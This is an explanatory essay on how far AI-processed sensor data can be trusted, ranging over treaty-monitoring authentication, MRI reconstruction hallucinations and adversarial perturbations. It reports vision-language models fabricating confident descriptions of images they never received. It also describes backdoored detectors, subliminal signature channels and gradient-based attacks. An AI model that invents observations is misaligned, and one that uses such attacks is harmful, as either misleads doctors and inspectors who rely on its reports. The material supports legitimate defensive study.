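# Trusting sensor data that an AI model has processed

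## What happens to a sensor reading before anyone relies on it?

A sensor measures something in the world and records it as numbers. A camera chip measures light, a seismometer measures the shaking of the ground, and a hospital scanner picks up radio signals from the body. Each produces a long string of digits that few people could read. Software has always processed those digits before they reach the person who needs them, but the kind of software has changed. Machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, now clean up the picture, mark what is in it and often describe it in words. A doctor, a satellite analyst or an arms inspector may act on the description without opening the original data.

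Cryptography and statistics both help determine how far an AI model's description of sensor data is still evidence about the world. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a file, while statistics sets limits on what any processing can recover. Much of this problem first came up in arms control, where two hostile governments had to believe the same instrument. The engineers who arranged this had to work out exactly what each side was being asked to believe.

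### From the scene to the decision

Suppose a state keeps sealed containers of nuclear material in a hall, under an agreement with a foreign inspectorate. One camera faces the containers and the only door. It takes a frame every minute, which makes 720 frames between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., most of them nearly dark. The inspector works in another country and has many such halls to watch.

A camera watches the hall overnight. For each frame it produces raw data, meaning the sensor's digitised signal before any model has changed or interpreted it. Here the raw data is a grid of brightness values, speckled with the random noise that every chip produces in poor light. A denoiser, a model trained on pairs of noisy and clean photographs, replaces that grid with a smoother one. A detector then searches the smoothed picture for people. It puts a box around each candidate and gives the box a score between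 0 and 1, and the software discards every box that scores below some threshold, say 0.5. In the morning a language model takes the night's log and writes a sentence for the inspector, "Nobody entered the hall." The inspector uses that sentence to decide whether to close the file or send a team.

The denoiser, detector and language model are all processing models, meaning machine-learning models that reconstruct, enhance, classify or summarise raw data. The inspector is the relying party, the person or system that acts on the result. The models reduce 720 grids of perhaps two million numbers each to four or five words, which don't show that a box scored 0.48 at ten past three. If the site deletes its raw frames to save space, nobody can go back and check them.

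### Four questions about one sentence

An inspector deciding how far to trust the sentence has four things to check. The first is origin, or whether the data came from this camera. The second is integrity, or whether the data have changed since a stated point, such as the moment of recording. The third is fidelity, or whether the processed output contains only what the raw data support. The fourth is truth, or whether the hall is as the sentence describes it.

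A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. If somebody on the network between the hall and the inspectorate paints a figure out of frame 550, the frames still come from the right camera, but their integrity is lost. If every frame arrives exactly as the chip recorded it, but the denoiser smooths a dim figure by the door into the wall behind, the frames have integrity and the report of an empty hall still lacks fidelity. Even if the models work perfectly, an intruder may have first fixed a printed photograph of the empty hall in front of the lens, in which case the summary matches the raw data but is false.

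A report can also be true without being evidence. A broken summariser that writes "nobody entered the hall" every morning, whatever the log contains, will be right almost every morning, because people rarely enter. Even a long record of correct reports from quiet nights therefore gives the inspector little reason to trust the summariser on a night when someone does enter.

Older work mostly dealt with origin and integrity, and called both "authentication". In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, says authentication aims to verify both who originated a message and that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it. Repetition matters because if Monday's camera frames are sent again on Tuesday, a check for altered pixels won't detect it. Simmons notes that theorists usually treat the two aims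 as inseparable, although some results of the 1980s had begun to separate them.

Arms-control specialists use "authentication" more broadly. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) uses it to mean both confidence that the monitoring hardware and software report accurately on the monitored items and assurance that the data came from the specified equipment, in the right time window, unaltered. Under that definition, a denoiser or detector is part of the equipment that must be authenticated, and checking the transmitted file cannot show whether that component reports accurately.

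### Three ways to get a wrong report

When the inspector receives a false "nobody entered", the cause may be an unintended model error. The detector may have been trained on few examples of crouching people in bad light, and so given this one a score of 0.4. Such errors can also add details that aren't there. Engineers call an invented detail a hallucination when neither the raw data nor the scene supports it.

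Someone may also have manipulated the input. The photograph over the lens is a crude example that would fool a human viewer too. An intruder might instead wear a jacket with a pattern that makes the detector miss the wearer, even though a guard looking at the same frame would see someone there. An attacker with access to the scene, or to the data before they reach the model, can do this without altering the model.

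The third possibility is that a supplier, or someone who got into the supplier's systems, has tampered with the detector's model so that it ignores anyone carrying a certain object. This hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the detector behaves normally until the object appears.

All three produce the same sentence in the morning, so the inspector cannot tell them apart by reading it, but they need largely different remedies. More training examples may fix the honest error but leave the backdoor in place, and a guarantee that the model is exactly the one the supplier shipped does not help if the fault was already in it.

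### What processing can and cannot add

A denoised picture looks as if it contains more than the noisy one. In one exact sense it cannot. Write S for the scene, R for the raw data and O for the processed output. The mutual information I(S; R) measures, in bits, how much a knowledge of R reduces one's uncertainty about S on average. If the output depends on the scene only by way of the raw data, then

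I(S; O) ≤ I(S; R).

This is the data processing inequality. The proof is short. The information that R and O together carry about S splits up in two ways:

I(S; R, O) = I(S; R) + I(S; O | R) = I(S; O) + I(S; R | O).

The term I(S; O | R) is zero because someone who has the raw data learns nothing more about the scene from a calculation made on that data. The term I(S; R | O) cannot be negative, which leaves the inequality I(S; O) ≤ I(S; R).

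Each processing step can lose information that no later step can recover. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a person is in the hall, and that the raw frame is simplified to a yes-or-no signal that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The signal carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know whether someone is there. If the detector reverses the answer at random in 5 per cent of cases, the combined error rises to 14 per cent and the information falls to 0.42 bits. If a summariser then reverses a further 2 per cent of answers at random, the information falls to about 0.38 bits.

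A trained model does have a second input, though. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, carry knowledge of their own. With W for the weights, the bound becomes

I(S; O) ≤ I(S; R) + I(S; W | R),

and the last term is what training can contribute. A denoiser trained on daylight photographs of this very hall can draw the edge of the door sharply where the raw frame holds only speckle, and the edge will probably be in the right place. That is real information about the hall. But it is information about how the hall usually looks, and the inspector wants to know whether tonight was different. Weights that somebody fixed months ago hold nothing on that beyond the general odds.

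Processing is still useful. People cannot read speckled grids, let alone 720 of them a night, and a good denoiser makes visible a figure that was already in the readings. The danger is that a clean picture persuades people more than a noisy one, even though it contains at best the same evidence about tonight.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Mature techniques exist for checking where a sensor reading came from and whether it has been altered, and Omura describes them in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*. They start with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two files that give the same string, so changing even one pixel of a frame changes the hash.

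A hash alone doesn't protect the frame, because a forger who alters the frame can compute a new hash to go with it. The camera therefore signs each frame using a secret key. Anyone can get the matching public key, but there is no practical way to compute the secret key from it. In the version Omura describes, the camera computes the hash of the frame, encrypts it with the secret key and sends the result as the signature. The inspector computes the hash of the frame that arrived, decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the two. If they match, whoever held the secret key signed this frame, and nobody has changed it since. Because the signature depends on the contents of the frame, a forger can't reuse it on a different frame as he could photocopy a handwritten signature onto another contract.

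The inspector still has to know that the public key belongs to the camera in the hall and not to a laptop next door. A certification centre, which works rather like a notary, confirms this by signing a certificate, a short record of the camera's name and public key. Anyone who has the centre's own public key can check the certificate. Somebody must still identify the camera correctly when the centre issues the certificate, and Omura assumes that this step happens without fraud.

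Someone might also find a weakness in the mathematics behind a signature. Simmons distinguishes provably secure schemes, which resist an opponent with any amount of computing power, from computationally secure ones, which an opponent could forge in principle but cannot in practice because the calculation is too hard. The digital signatures in common use are computationally secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No system in production was affected. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stated jointly that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute,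 were unaffected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Anyone who learns to forge a scheme's signatures can make a new frame with an earlier date on it, so an archive of signed frames needs to sign its old frames again under a stronger scheme before that happens.

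### An instrument that two enemies could believe

In the early 1970s, Sandia faced a problem much like the inspector's. The United States wanted seismic stations on Soviet soil to verify a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet side, the host, would accept the stations only if it could read everything they sent, since they might otherwise transmit other intelligence. The American side, the monitor, had to be sure that the host could not send it a forged record showing no seismic activity. Ordinary encryption would have protected the monitor against forgery, but it would also have prevented the host from reading the data.

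In 1972, before public-key cryptography appeared in the open literature, Simmons and his colleagues Stewart and Stokes found a compromise. The station sent its data unencrypted and appended a short authenticator, computed from the entire message by repeated encryption under a secret key. The monitor later gave the host the key, so the host could check that the authenticator contained nothing except what the data required. Simmons points out the irony that both sides relied on the same hard problem. The host would have to break the cipher to forge a message, and the monitor would have to break it to find a false key that made a hidden message look like a genuine authenticator. The host had to wait for each key, but using a fresh key for every block of data cut the wait to roughly the delay of a two-way satellite link.

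Two-key cryptography removed it altogether. The monitor could now put a secret encryption key in the borehole with the seismometers, in a package that would destroy the key if anyone tampered with it. The host could be given the decryption key in advance. Each message included the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. The monitor could recognise a genuine message by these fields, since a forged one would almost certainly decrypt to nonsense where the date should be.

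The remaining gap was political, because the monitor knew the secret key and could use it to forge messages. If the United States took a recording of an explosion to the United Nations, the host could call it an American fabrication, and nobody could prove otherwise. The designers considered a single key to which each party would contribute a part. According to Simmons, practical difficulties over trust in the equipment, rather than the logic of the protocol, led them to a clumsier design. It used a chain of separate signing devices, one for each party and one for any arbiter. Each device was built by its owner and had a key that only its owner knew, while everyone shared the decryption keys. A forger would then need the cooperation of all the parties. If the others conspired against the monitor, it would still know which messages were genuine, though it might be unable to convince anyone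 else.

The host was right to worry about hidden messages. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows that a valid signature can carry a secret message. Some signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, and a sender can replace that number with a message. Everyone can still verify the signature, but a partner who knows the secret key can also recover the message. The hidden channel can carry as much as the open one. In the storage hall, the state that owns the building should worry about this if the foreign inspectorate supplied the camera.

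Much of the Sandia work was put into practice. Sandia's report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations of the International Monitoring System, the network that monitors for nuclear tests. Sandia's slides *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describe how the network does this. Each station generates its keys inside a security token and signs its data, a switch on the vault reports intrusions in the same data stream, and the data centre excludes anything with a failed signature from its search for explosions. Stations also require signatures on incoming commands, including calibration commands, because a false calibration would corrupt the readings before the station signed them. The network also monitors each station's background for sudden changes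 and compares its signals with those of other stations. These checks can cast doubt on a record even when its signature is valid.

In 1988 Simmons announced a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. As the abstract states, the solution assumes that a suitable data acquisition system already exists and that deception is possible only by forging, modifying or retransmitting the data. These assumptions are reasonable for a seismometer at the bottom of a concreted borehole, because the instrument registers any attempt to dig it out and the signed waveform is close to what the analyst will study.

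In the storage hall, the assumption fails at the denoiser. If the camera signs each frame as it leaves the chip, the signature covers the raw data but not the output of the three models that follow. If it signs after denoising, as it might when the denoiser is built into the camera, the signature protects a picture that a model has already changed. The summariser could also sign its sentence, but the inspector would then know only which machine wrote "nobody entered the hall". With Simmons's result, each party needed to trust only the part it had contributed. An inspector who reads the output of a detector supplied by the host must trust the host's part too.

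## Can an honest model add or remove things?

Suppose the host of the storage hall is honest, nobody has tampered with the denoiser, every signature is valid, and the engineers trained the model carefully. The model can still smooth away someone standing by the door, or draw a figure where there was only speckle. Most sensors record too little to determine what the scene looked like, so a model that turns the recording into a clean picture has to fill in the rest from its training.

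### Why reconstruction needs guesses

Engineers describe a measurement with the equation

y = Ax + n.

Here x is the scene, written as a list of brightness values, and A is a table of numbers describing how the sensor mixes those values. The noise is n, and the raw data is y. Reconstruction means working backwards from y to x.

Suppose a scene has only two pixels and a noiseless sensor records only their sum. If the sensor reads 10, the scene may have been (5, 5), an even grey, or (9, 1), a bright spot next to a dark one. The usual check on a reconstruction is to put it through A and see whether the result matches y. Both candidates give exactly 10, so no comparison with the measurement can tell them apart.

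The two scenes differ by (4, −4), which adds up to zero, so the sensor doesn't register the difference. A sensor's null space is the set of all changes it cannot register, meaning every v for which Av = 0. Here the null space is every pair (t, −t). If noise might have shifted the reading by up to 1, any pair that adds up to between 9 and 11 also fits the reading.

The model's prior, its learned expectation of what scenes usually look like, determines the choice. If 99 in 100 training scenes with a sum of 10 were (5, 5) and one was (9, 1), a model trained to keep its average squared error low will output their weighted average, (5.04, 4.96). If the spot was real, the picture shows it at 1 per cent of its true contrast. A generative model, which draws a plausible scene at random, will instead show a full-strength spot one time in a hundred, whether or not there is one. It therefore misses 99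 per cent of real spots and adds a spot to 1 per cent of plain scenes. Neither model's errors come from a fault in training, since both models reflect the odds correctly.

Hospital MRI scanners have the same problem on a much larger scale. They record how strongly coarse and fine wave patterns, called spatial frequencies, are present in the body, and software turns these measurements into an image. Recording every frequency would take several hours instead of the usual few minutes, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), so clinics skip many. The null space then contains every pattern made up entirely of skipped frequencies.

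Some details that matter to a doctor can hide in the null space. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) tested this on brain scans with simulated eightfold acceleration, which skips about seven-eighths of the frequencies. They cut a detail out of one patient's scan, kept only its null-space part, and pasted that into another patient's scan. Blood vessels and a cyst still looked realistic but barely changed the simulated measurement, and a standard reconstruction network produced almost the same picture with and without them. A patient who really had that cyst would have received a scan that didn't show it. A brain mass was harder to hide because much of it showed up in the measurement and its null-space part looked quite different from the original.

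The same paper gives a lower bound on the error. If two realistic scenes fit one measurement, any picture must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. In the two-pixel case, the safest output is (7, 3), which is wrong by 2 in each pixel whichever scene was real. A model can do better on one scene only by doing worse on the other. If it outputs (9, 1), the picture is exactly right if the spot exists and wrong by 4 in each pixel if it doesn't.

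Iagaru and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sharpens blurred handwritten digits, which they trained three times with different amounts of noise. When trained without noise, the network added no false details to 100 test digits, even though its training set contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. False strokes became more common as the noise increased, and one 4 became a 9.

### What counts as a hallucination

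The null space also gives a way to define the error. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, start from the pseudoinverse A⁺, a standard formula that returns the solution with nothing in the null space. For a reading of 10 it returns (5, 5). Any reconstruction x̂ then splits into a part that the sensor measures, A⁺Ax̂, and a null-space part, x̂ − A⁺Ax̂. Checking each part pixel by pixel gives two "hallucination maps":

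measurement map = A⁺Ax̂ − A⁺y

null-space map = (x̂ − A⁺Ax̂) − (x − A⁺Ax)

The null-space map counts only those pixels where the model's output has some null-space content.

If a model returns (7, 5), the measured part of its output is (6, 6), and the measurement map is (1, 1). This output conflicts with the sensor data, and anyone with the raw data can detect the conflict. If the model returns (9, 1) for a scene that was really (5, 5), the measurement map is zero and the null-space map is (4, −4). But computing the null-space map requires the true scene, x, which nobody has for an ordinary patient. In practice the unrecoverable part is larger, because the sensor records some components too faintly to survive the noise, and Bhadra and colleagues assign these to the null space too.

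Their definition of hallucination covers additions better than losses. If the scene was (9, 1) and the model returns (5, 5), the null-space map is zero because the model added nothing there, even though the spot is gone. Radiologists tend to use the word more broadly. For example, Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, count both lesions that a tool invents and real lesions that it removes.

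To test how a prior performs on images unlike its training data, Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on 2,500 adult brain images. They then gave it simulated MRI data with two-thirds of the frequencies missing. On other adult images, it made visibly smaller null-space errors than two methods that use no training images. On children's brains, it lost this advantage and produced false structures. *Investigating medical imaging hallucinations* (Shelton, 2022) describes one of them, a realistic fold of brain tissue that the child did not have. The children's images also came from different scanners, so age may not be the whole explanation.

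### What faster scans gain and lose

Hospitals have good reasons to accept some guessing. A shorter MRI scan is easier on the patient, is less affected by movement and frees the machine for the next person. Haller et al. cite a study of 7,346 examinations in which one AI tool cut scanning time by up to 53 per cent and another by up to 27 per cent. CT uses X-rays and PET uses a radioactive tracer, so for those scans the benefit can be a lower radiation dose.

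Some of the results are very good. *Maintaining SUV Accuracy in Low-Count PET with PETfectior* (2025) compared full PET scans with versions that kept half the detected radiation and went through an AI denoiser. Across 198 studies with 1,649 lesions, the denoised versions missed none and produced one false positive. They also showed six lesions absent from the full scans. Experts judged four of these to be real lesions that the full scans, used as the reference, had missed because the patient moved during the longer recording.

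In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain. Their false positives fell from 95 to 72, 166 to 133 and 71 to 39 when an ordinary deep-learning reconstruction was replaced with a super-resolution model, which adds finer detail than the scanner recorded. *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* reports that two neuroradiologists, who didn't know which scans were which, rated scans with simulated twofold acceleration about as highly as standard ones. Such ratings are weaker evidence than lesion counts, because a scan that has lost a small lesion may still look excellent.

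Failures have appeared in all three kinds of scan. *UniPET* (2026) compares several AI denoisers on low-dose PET and finds that all of them make lesions easier to detect overall. In one example, however, three of the denoisers removed lesions that were already easy to see in the noisy input. For MRI, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* reprints one image with an added fold in the brain and another that is missing the signs of a torn knee cartilage. The paper's own experiments test deliberate manipulation, but these two errors occurred in ordinary use.

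A model can also make scans look slightly more like disease, even when no disease is present. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, four readers scored how visible a stroke was. AI reconstruction raised the scores of both stroke patients and the control group. With AI reconstruction, two neuroradiologists more often put the chance of a lesion above 75 per cent in controls, by 8 and 16 percentage points. Some of the apparent gain in sensitivity was therefore a general shift towards seeing lesions.

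*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to count such errors. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Their method divides the AI image and a fully measured reference into small squares, then compares each matching pair at every level of detail, from coarse to fine. It flags a square if the two images stop agreeing at too coarse a level. A score for the whole image can miss a small false structure because the rest of the image is correct.

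The CT test used 188 images from one patient, which two networks had to sharpen fourfold. The method flagged between 3.7 and 7.5 per cent of the squares. In one place a single loop of bowel had become two. In another, fat had turned into air, which radiologists are trained to look for in places where it shouldn't be. The network with the better conventional scores had more flagged squares, although some of the extra ones may be false alarms. For MRI, Kc and colleagues compared several ways of making an image from full or reduced data:

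| Reconstruction | Share of data measured | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | Practically all | 1.0% |
| Standard formula | Half | 11.2% |
| Standard formula | A third | 30.6% |
| U-Net | A third | 21.9% |
| Hand-designed prior, no training | A third | 21.4% |

The U-Net made up for some of the loss from the missing data, but it fell far short of the full scan and did no better than a hand-designed rule that favours smooth regions with sharp edges. The figures come from four MRI images of children and a network trained on adults, so they are not error rates for hospital scanners. The researchers also tuned the CT threshold on images from the patient they tested. The method needs a full scan for comparison, so it is useful for testing a product but not for checking an ordinary patient's accelerated scan.

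The pasting technique of Iagaru and colleagues doesn't require such a reference. A radiologist who has the measurement and the finished picture can choose a detail, such as a cyst, and test whether it could be added to the picture or removed from it without noticeably changing the measurement. If it could, the scan cannot show whether the cyst is there. The method works only if the user has an exact description of A, and scanner manufacturers often don't give users access to the data that go into their models.

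Haller et al. think hallucinations are probably rare in commercial MRI tools, which typically speed up a scan two to four times, but they also call the problem poorly investigated. Of the 93 manufacturer-supplied studies they surveyed, 90 per cent measured noise or contrast over a large region, while only 29 per cent clearly examined small lesions, which are the ones at risk. In a study of 94 brain metastases, accelerated scans missed five, and those under 4 millimetres were more likely to be missed. In one of Haller et al.'s examples, suspected tiny metastases vanished from a scan made with a commercial tool and reappeared on the next standard scan. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly warns that large dose cuts can make small, faint lesions fade even as the noise figures improve.

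In a 2026 comparison by Hakim and colleagues, which Iagaru and colleagues quote, one commercial reconstruction tool introduced new artefacts (features that don't correspond to the anatomy) in 84.8 per cent of accelerated sequences. Overall quality was still as good as the standard scan or better in 95.7 per cent. The 84.8 per cent is not a rate of false lesions, because many artefacts would never be mistaken for disease. In two patients, however, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and ruling them out required other images from the same examination. A clinic that replaces its standard sequence with the accelerated one no longer has the standard image, which is the most direct comparison.

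### Zoomed photographs and swapped digits

A camera pixel adds up all the light that falls on it. Enlarging a picture beyond what the camera resolved therefore means dividing one measured number among several new pixels, as in the two-pixel problem.

The loss can be measured for satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the ground in pixels 10 metres wide, and some models sharpen these to 2.5 metres, turning each measured pixel into sixteen. Iagaru and colleagues found that they could change buildings from good repair to bad with almost no effect on the 10-metre image, so no model can determine the buildings' condition from that image alone. Removing a group of houses did leave a trace, so an analyst can put more trust in the presence of houses than in their condition. Across more than 160,000 small patches, the sharpening model's worst-case error was close to the theoretical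 minimum, so a better model could hardly have improved on it. Only a better camera or a second source of data would help.

At its longest zoom settings, Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone enhances photos with a diffusion model, a generative model that starts from noise and removes it in steps until a plausible picture remains. Leaves and brickwork look convincing, and few people mind if the leaves are slightly out of place, but the exact shape of a face or a line of text matters. Google has the model avoid people, and the phone saves the original beside the enhanced version so its owner can see what changed. Comparing the two helps when the enhanced version contradicts the original, but if a blurred sign could be read in two ways, the original can't show which reading is correct.

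In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and an AI-enhanced still from a video of the shooting circulated online. It looked like a sharp press photograph, except that one of the agents had no head. A senator still displayed it in the US Senate. Viewers can notice a missing head, but if the same process changes the shape of something in a person's hand, the result may look natural. In a shooting, the dispute can be about what that object was.

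Software could change recorded details even before it learned from examples. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that Xerox office scanners were changing numbers in documents. On one building plan, a room of 21.11 square metres came out as 14.13. To save space, the scanners stored one copy of a small image patch and reused it in place of similar patches, but the test for similarity was too loose for small print. The wrong digits were as crisp as the right ones, so the page showed no sign of the error. Unlike an invented leaf in a zoomed photograph, this error contradicted the raw data. The sensor had recorded the right digits before compression replaced them, so a comparison with the uncompressed scan would have revealed the change. An office that had kept only the compressed file and thrown away the paper could no longer make that comparison.

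### Describing a picture that never arrived

Suppose the language model that writes the storage hall's morning sentence receives the frames directly, and one night a fault drops them on the way. In the equation, A is now zero, so every possible scene fits the measurement, and anything the model writes about the hall comes from its prior and the wording of the request. A reliable model would report that it had received no frames.

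*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would answer questions about images they had not been given. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. The researchers called an answer that did neither a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90 to 100 per cent for most models.

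The answers were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a structured radiology report on a non-existent chest X-ray and found nothing wrong. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, one model described kidney tissue and another described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Diagnoses of disease far outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and they included heart attacks and skin cancer that would call for urgent action. Disease may have predominated because published medical images mostly show it, which would make it the most likely guess. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment shows what happens when other software wrongly reports a successful upload. That fault is realistic, but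 narrower than forgetting to attach the image.

A high score on a test of image understanding gives a relying party little evidence that a model used the images, because the questions themselves evidently give away many of the answers. The researchers ran four models on six standard tests, with and without the images, and found that the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without them. That figure somewhat overstates the effect because it includes lucky guesses. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. The researchers also took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every image-capable model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, which luck cannot explain.

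Test designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On all three tests that the researchers tried, GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess than when it answered as though the image were there. The usual check may therefore miss some of these questions.

Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. They tested models from 2025 and ran most of the experiments through the interfaces that programmers use. Public chat services reported missing images more often, until the researchers added a line saying there was an attachment.

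Later work suggests that training can remove much of the fault. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces it to ordinary training, which includes no examples of how to respond when the image is blank or wrong. The remedy is to add examples with mismatched images. Across ten base models, this reduced the share of mirage answers to blank or wrong images from between 45 and 88 per cent to between 3 and 18 per cent. However, the retrained models sometimes declined to answer when the image was good. Mirages from blank images stopped, and the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right type, such as another person's chest X-ray. For the inspector, the equivalent would be a night of frames from a different storage hall.

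## Can someone mislead the model by changing only its input?

The errors described so far can occur without anyone trying to cause them. In the storage hall, however, the host owns the building, controls the lighting and may want to hide a visit. Suppose the host cannot alter the detector's weights or forge the camera's signature, but can slightly change the detector's input. A well-chosen change may lower a box's score from 0.9 to 0.4, which would make the software discard the box.

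An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. To find the worst one, an attacker looks for the change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here x is the input, f is the model, y is the right answer, and L measures how wrong the output is. The limit ε is the attacker's budget. Without it the attacker could replace the entire picture, which would fool a human guard as well. Researchers usually measure δ either by the largest change to any single pixel or by its length, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

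### How tiny changes add up

Take a very simple detector that looks at 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a person if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. In an ordinary image file that is two or three of the 255 steps between black and white, too little for most people to notice. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by

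10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If the score was 0.8, it is now −0.2, and the detector no longer reports the person.

If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as with a chosen change of the same size. A detector can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still be misled by someone who knows its weights. In this simple model, the ratio between the two effects grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so in a frame of two million pixels the chosen change moves the score about 1,400 times as much as random noise does.

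The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found instead that the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The 10,000-pixel example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable to them.

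Because a deep network's weights don't directly show the harmful direction, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel. He moves every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, reduces the total change if it exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. The method requires a copy of the model. An attacker without one can train a substitute and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the original.

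### Changes that a signature cannot reveal

A signature exposes any change made after the camera signs a frame, but not changes made earlier. The host might hang a patterned sheet behind the door, aim a lamp at the lens, or feed a false signal into the cable between the sensor chip and the part of the camera that signs. The camera then signs the altered data, and the inspector sees a valid signature.

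Changing the scene is harder than editing a file. A pattern on a jacket has to work from whatever angle and distance the camera sees it, and the wearer can't set two million pixels one by one. But the host has more freedom than the usual definition suggests. Researchers keep perturbations tiny so that a person looking at the picture won't notice them. In the hall, nobody looks at the pictures and the inspector reads only a sentence, so the pattern can be large and visible, as long as it would seem innocent if someone later viewed the frame.

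### The dispute over medical scans

Much of the research on perturbations concerns models that label pictures. A label can flip abruptly, because there has to be a boundary somewhere between "person" and "no person". A reconstruction model produces a whole image, which could in principle change smoothly with the input. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 over whether it does.

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or CT scans. With one network, a perturbation too small to see produced false structures that a doctor would have found hard to dismiss. With another, a heart symbol that the researchers had added to a brain scan faded and then vanished as the perturbation grew. The researchers also added playing-card symbols and lettering to scans as stand-ins for small tumours, and a network trained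 only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them. Three networks produced worse images when given more measurements than they had been trained on.

The same perturbations barely affected classical reconstruction methods, which rely on hand-written rules instead of training. This does not establish that the instability came from the networks rather than from the difficulty of the task, because Antun and colleagues designed every perturbation to degrade a particular network's reconstructions and then tried it on a classical method. They did not look for the perturbation that would degrade the classical method's reconstructions most.

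Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks and designed separate perturbations for the networks and for total-variation minimisation, a classical method with a proven limit on its error. In every task they found networks that were at least as robust as the classical method. They also found that some of the false features came from the perturbed data rather than from the network. When they gave the classical method measurements that they had altered to fool a network, the same false ellipses appeared in its picture.

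Training made a large difference. The error of one network, trained on noise-free measurements, rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15 per cent of the measurement. An otherwise identical network trained with random noise added to the measurements did not break down in this way. Genzel and colleagues don't claim that every network is stable, but they suggest that a lack of noise in training may explain some of the earlier failures.

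Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, ran a similar comparison on ten knee scans with simulated fourfold acceleration. They attacked two trained networks, an untrained network and a classical method, and found each vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for the classical method harmed it badly but had only a mild effect on a trained network, and the reverse was also true. The earlier result could therefore be correct and still mislead. The researchers did not rank the methods, because a search for the worst perturbation can always miss it, and a method may then look more robust than it is.

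There is also a mathematical reason to expect some instability. The two-pixel sensor from the previous section records only the sum of two pixels, so the plain scene (5, 5) gives a reading of 10, and the scene (9, 1.1), with a bright spot, gives 10.1. If a model reproduces both scenes exactly, a change of 0.1 in the reading moves the first pixel in its output from 5 to 9, and anyone who can change the reading by that much can make the spot appear or vanish. A model that always returns an even grey avoids this instability but never shows a spot. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) ("kernel" is another word for the null space) proves more generally that a method must be unstable somewhere near two scenes if it recovers both accurately and the sensor barely registers the difference between them.

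The theorem applies to hand-written methods as well as trained ones. A method's stability depends on how much detail it tries to recover beyond what the measurements support. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) similarly reports that networks often fail when they aim for very high accuracy and there is even a little noise, but can be very robust when the noise is high to begin with. This fits Genzel and colleagues' finding that adding noise in training helps.

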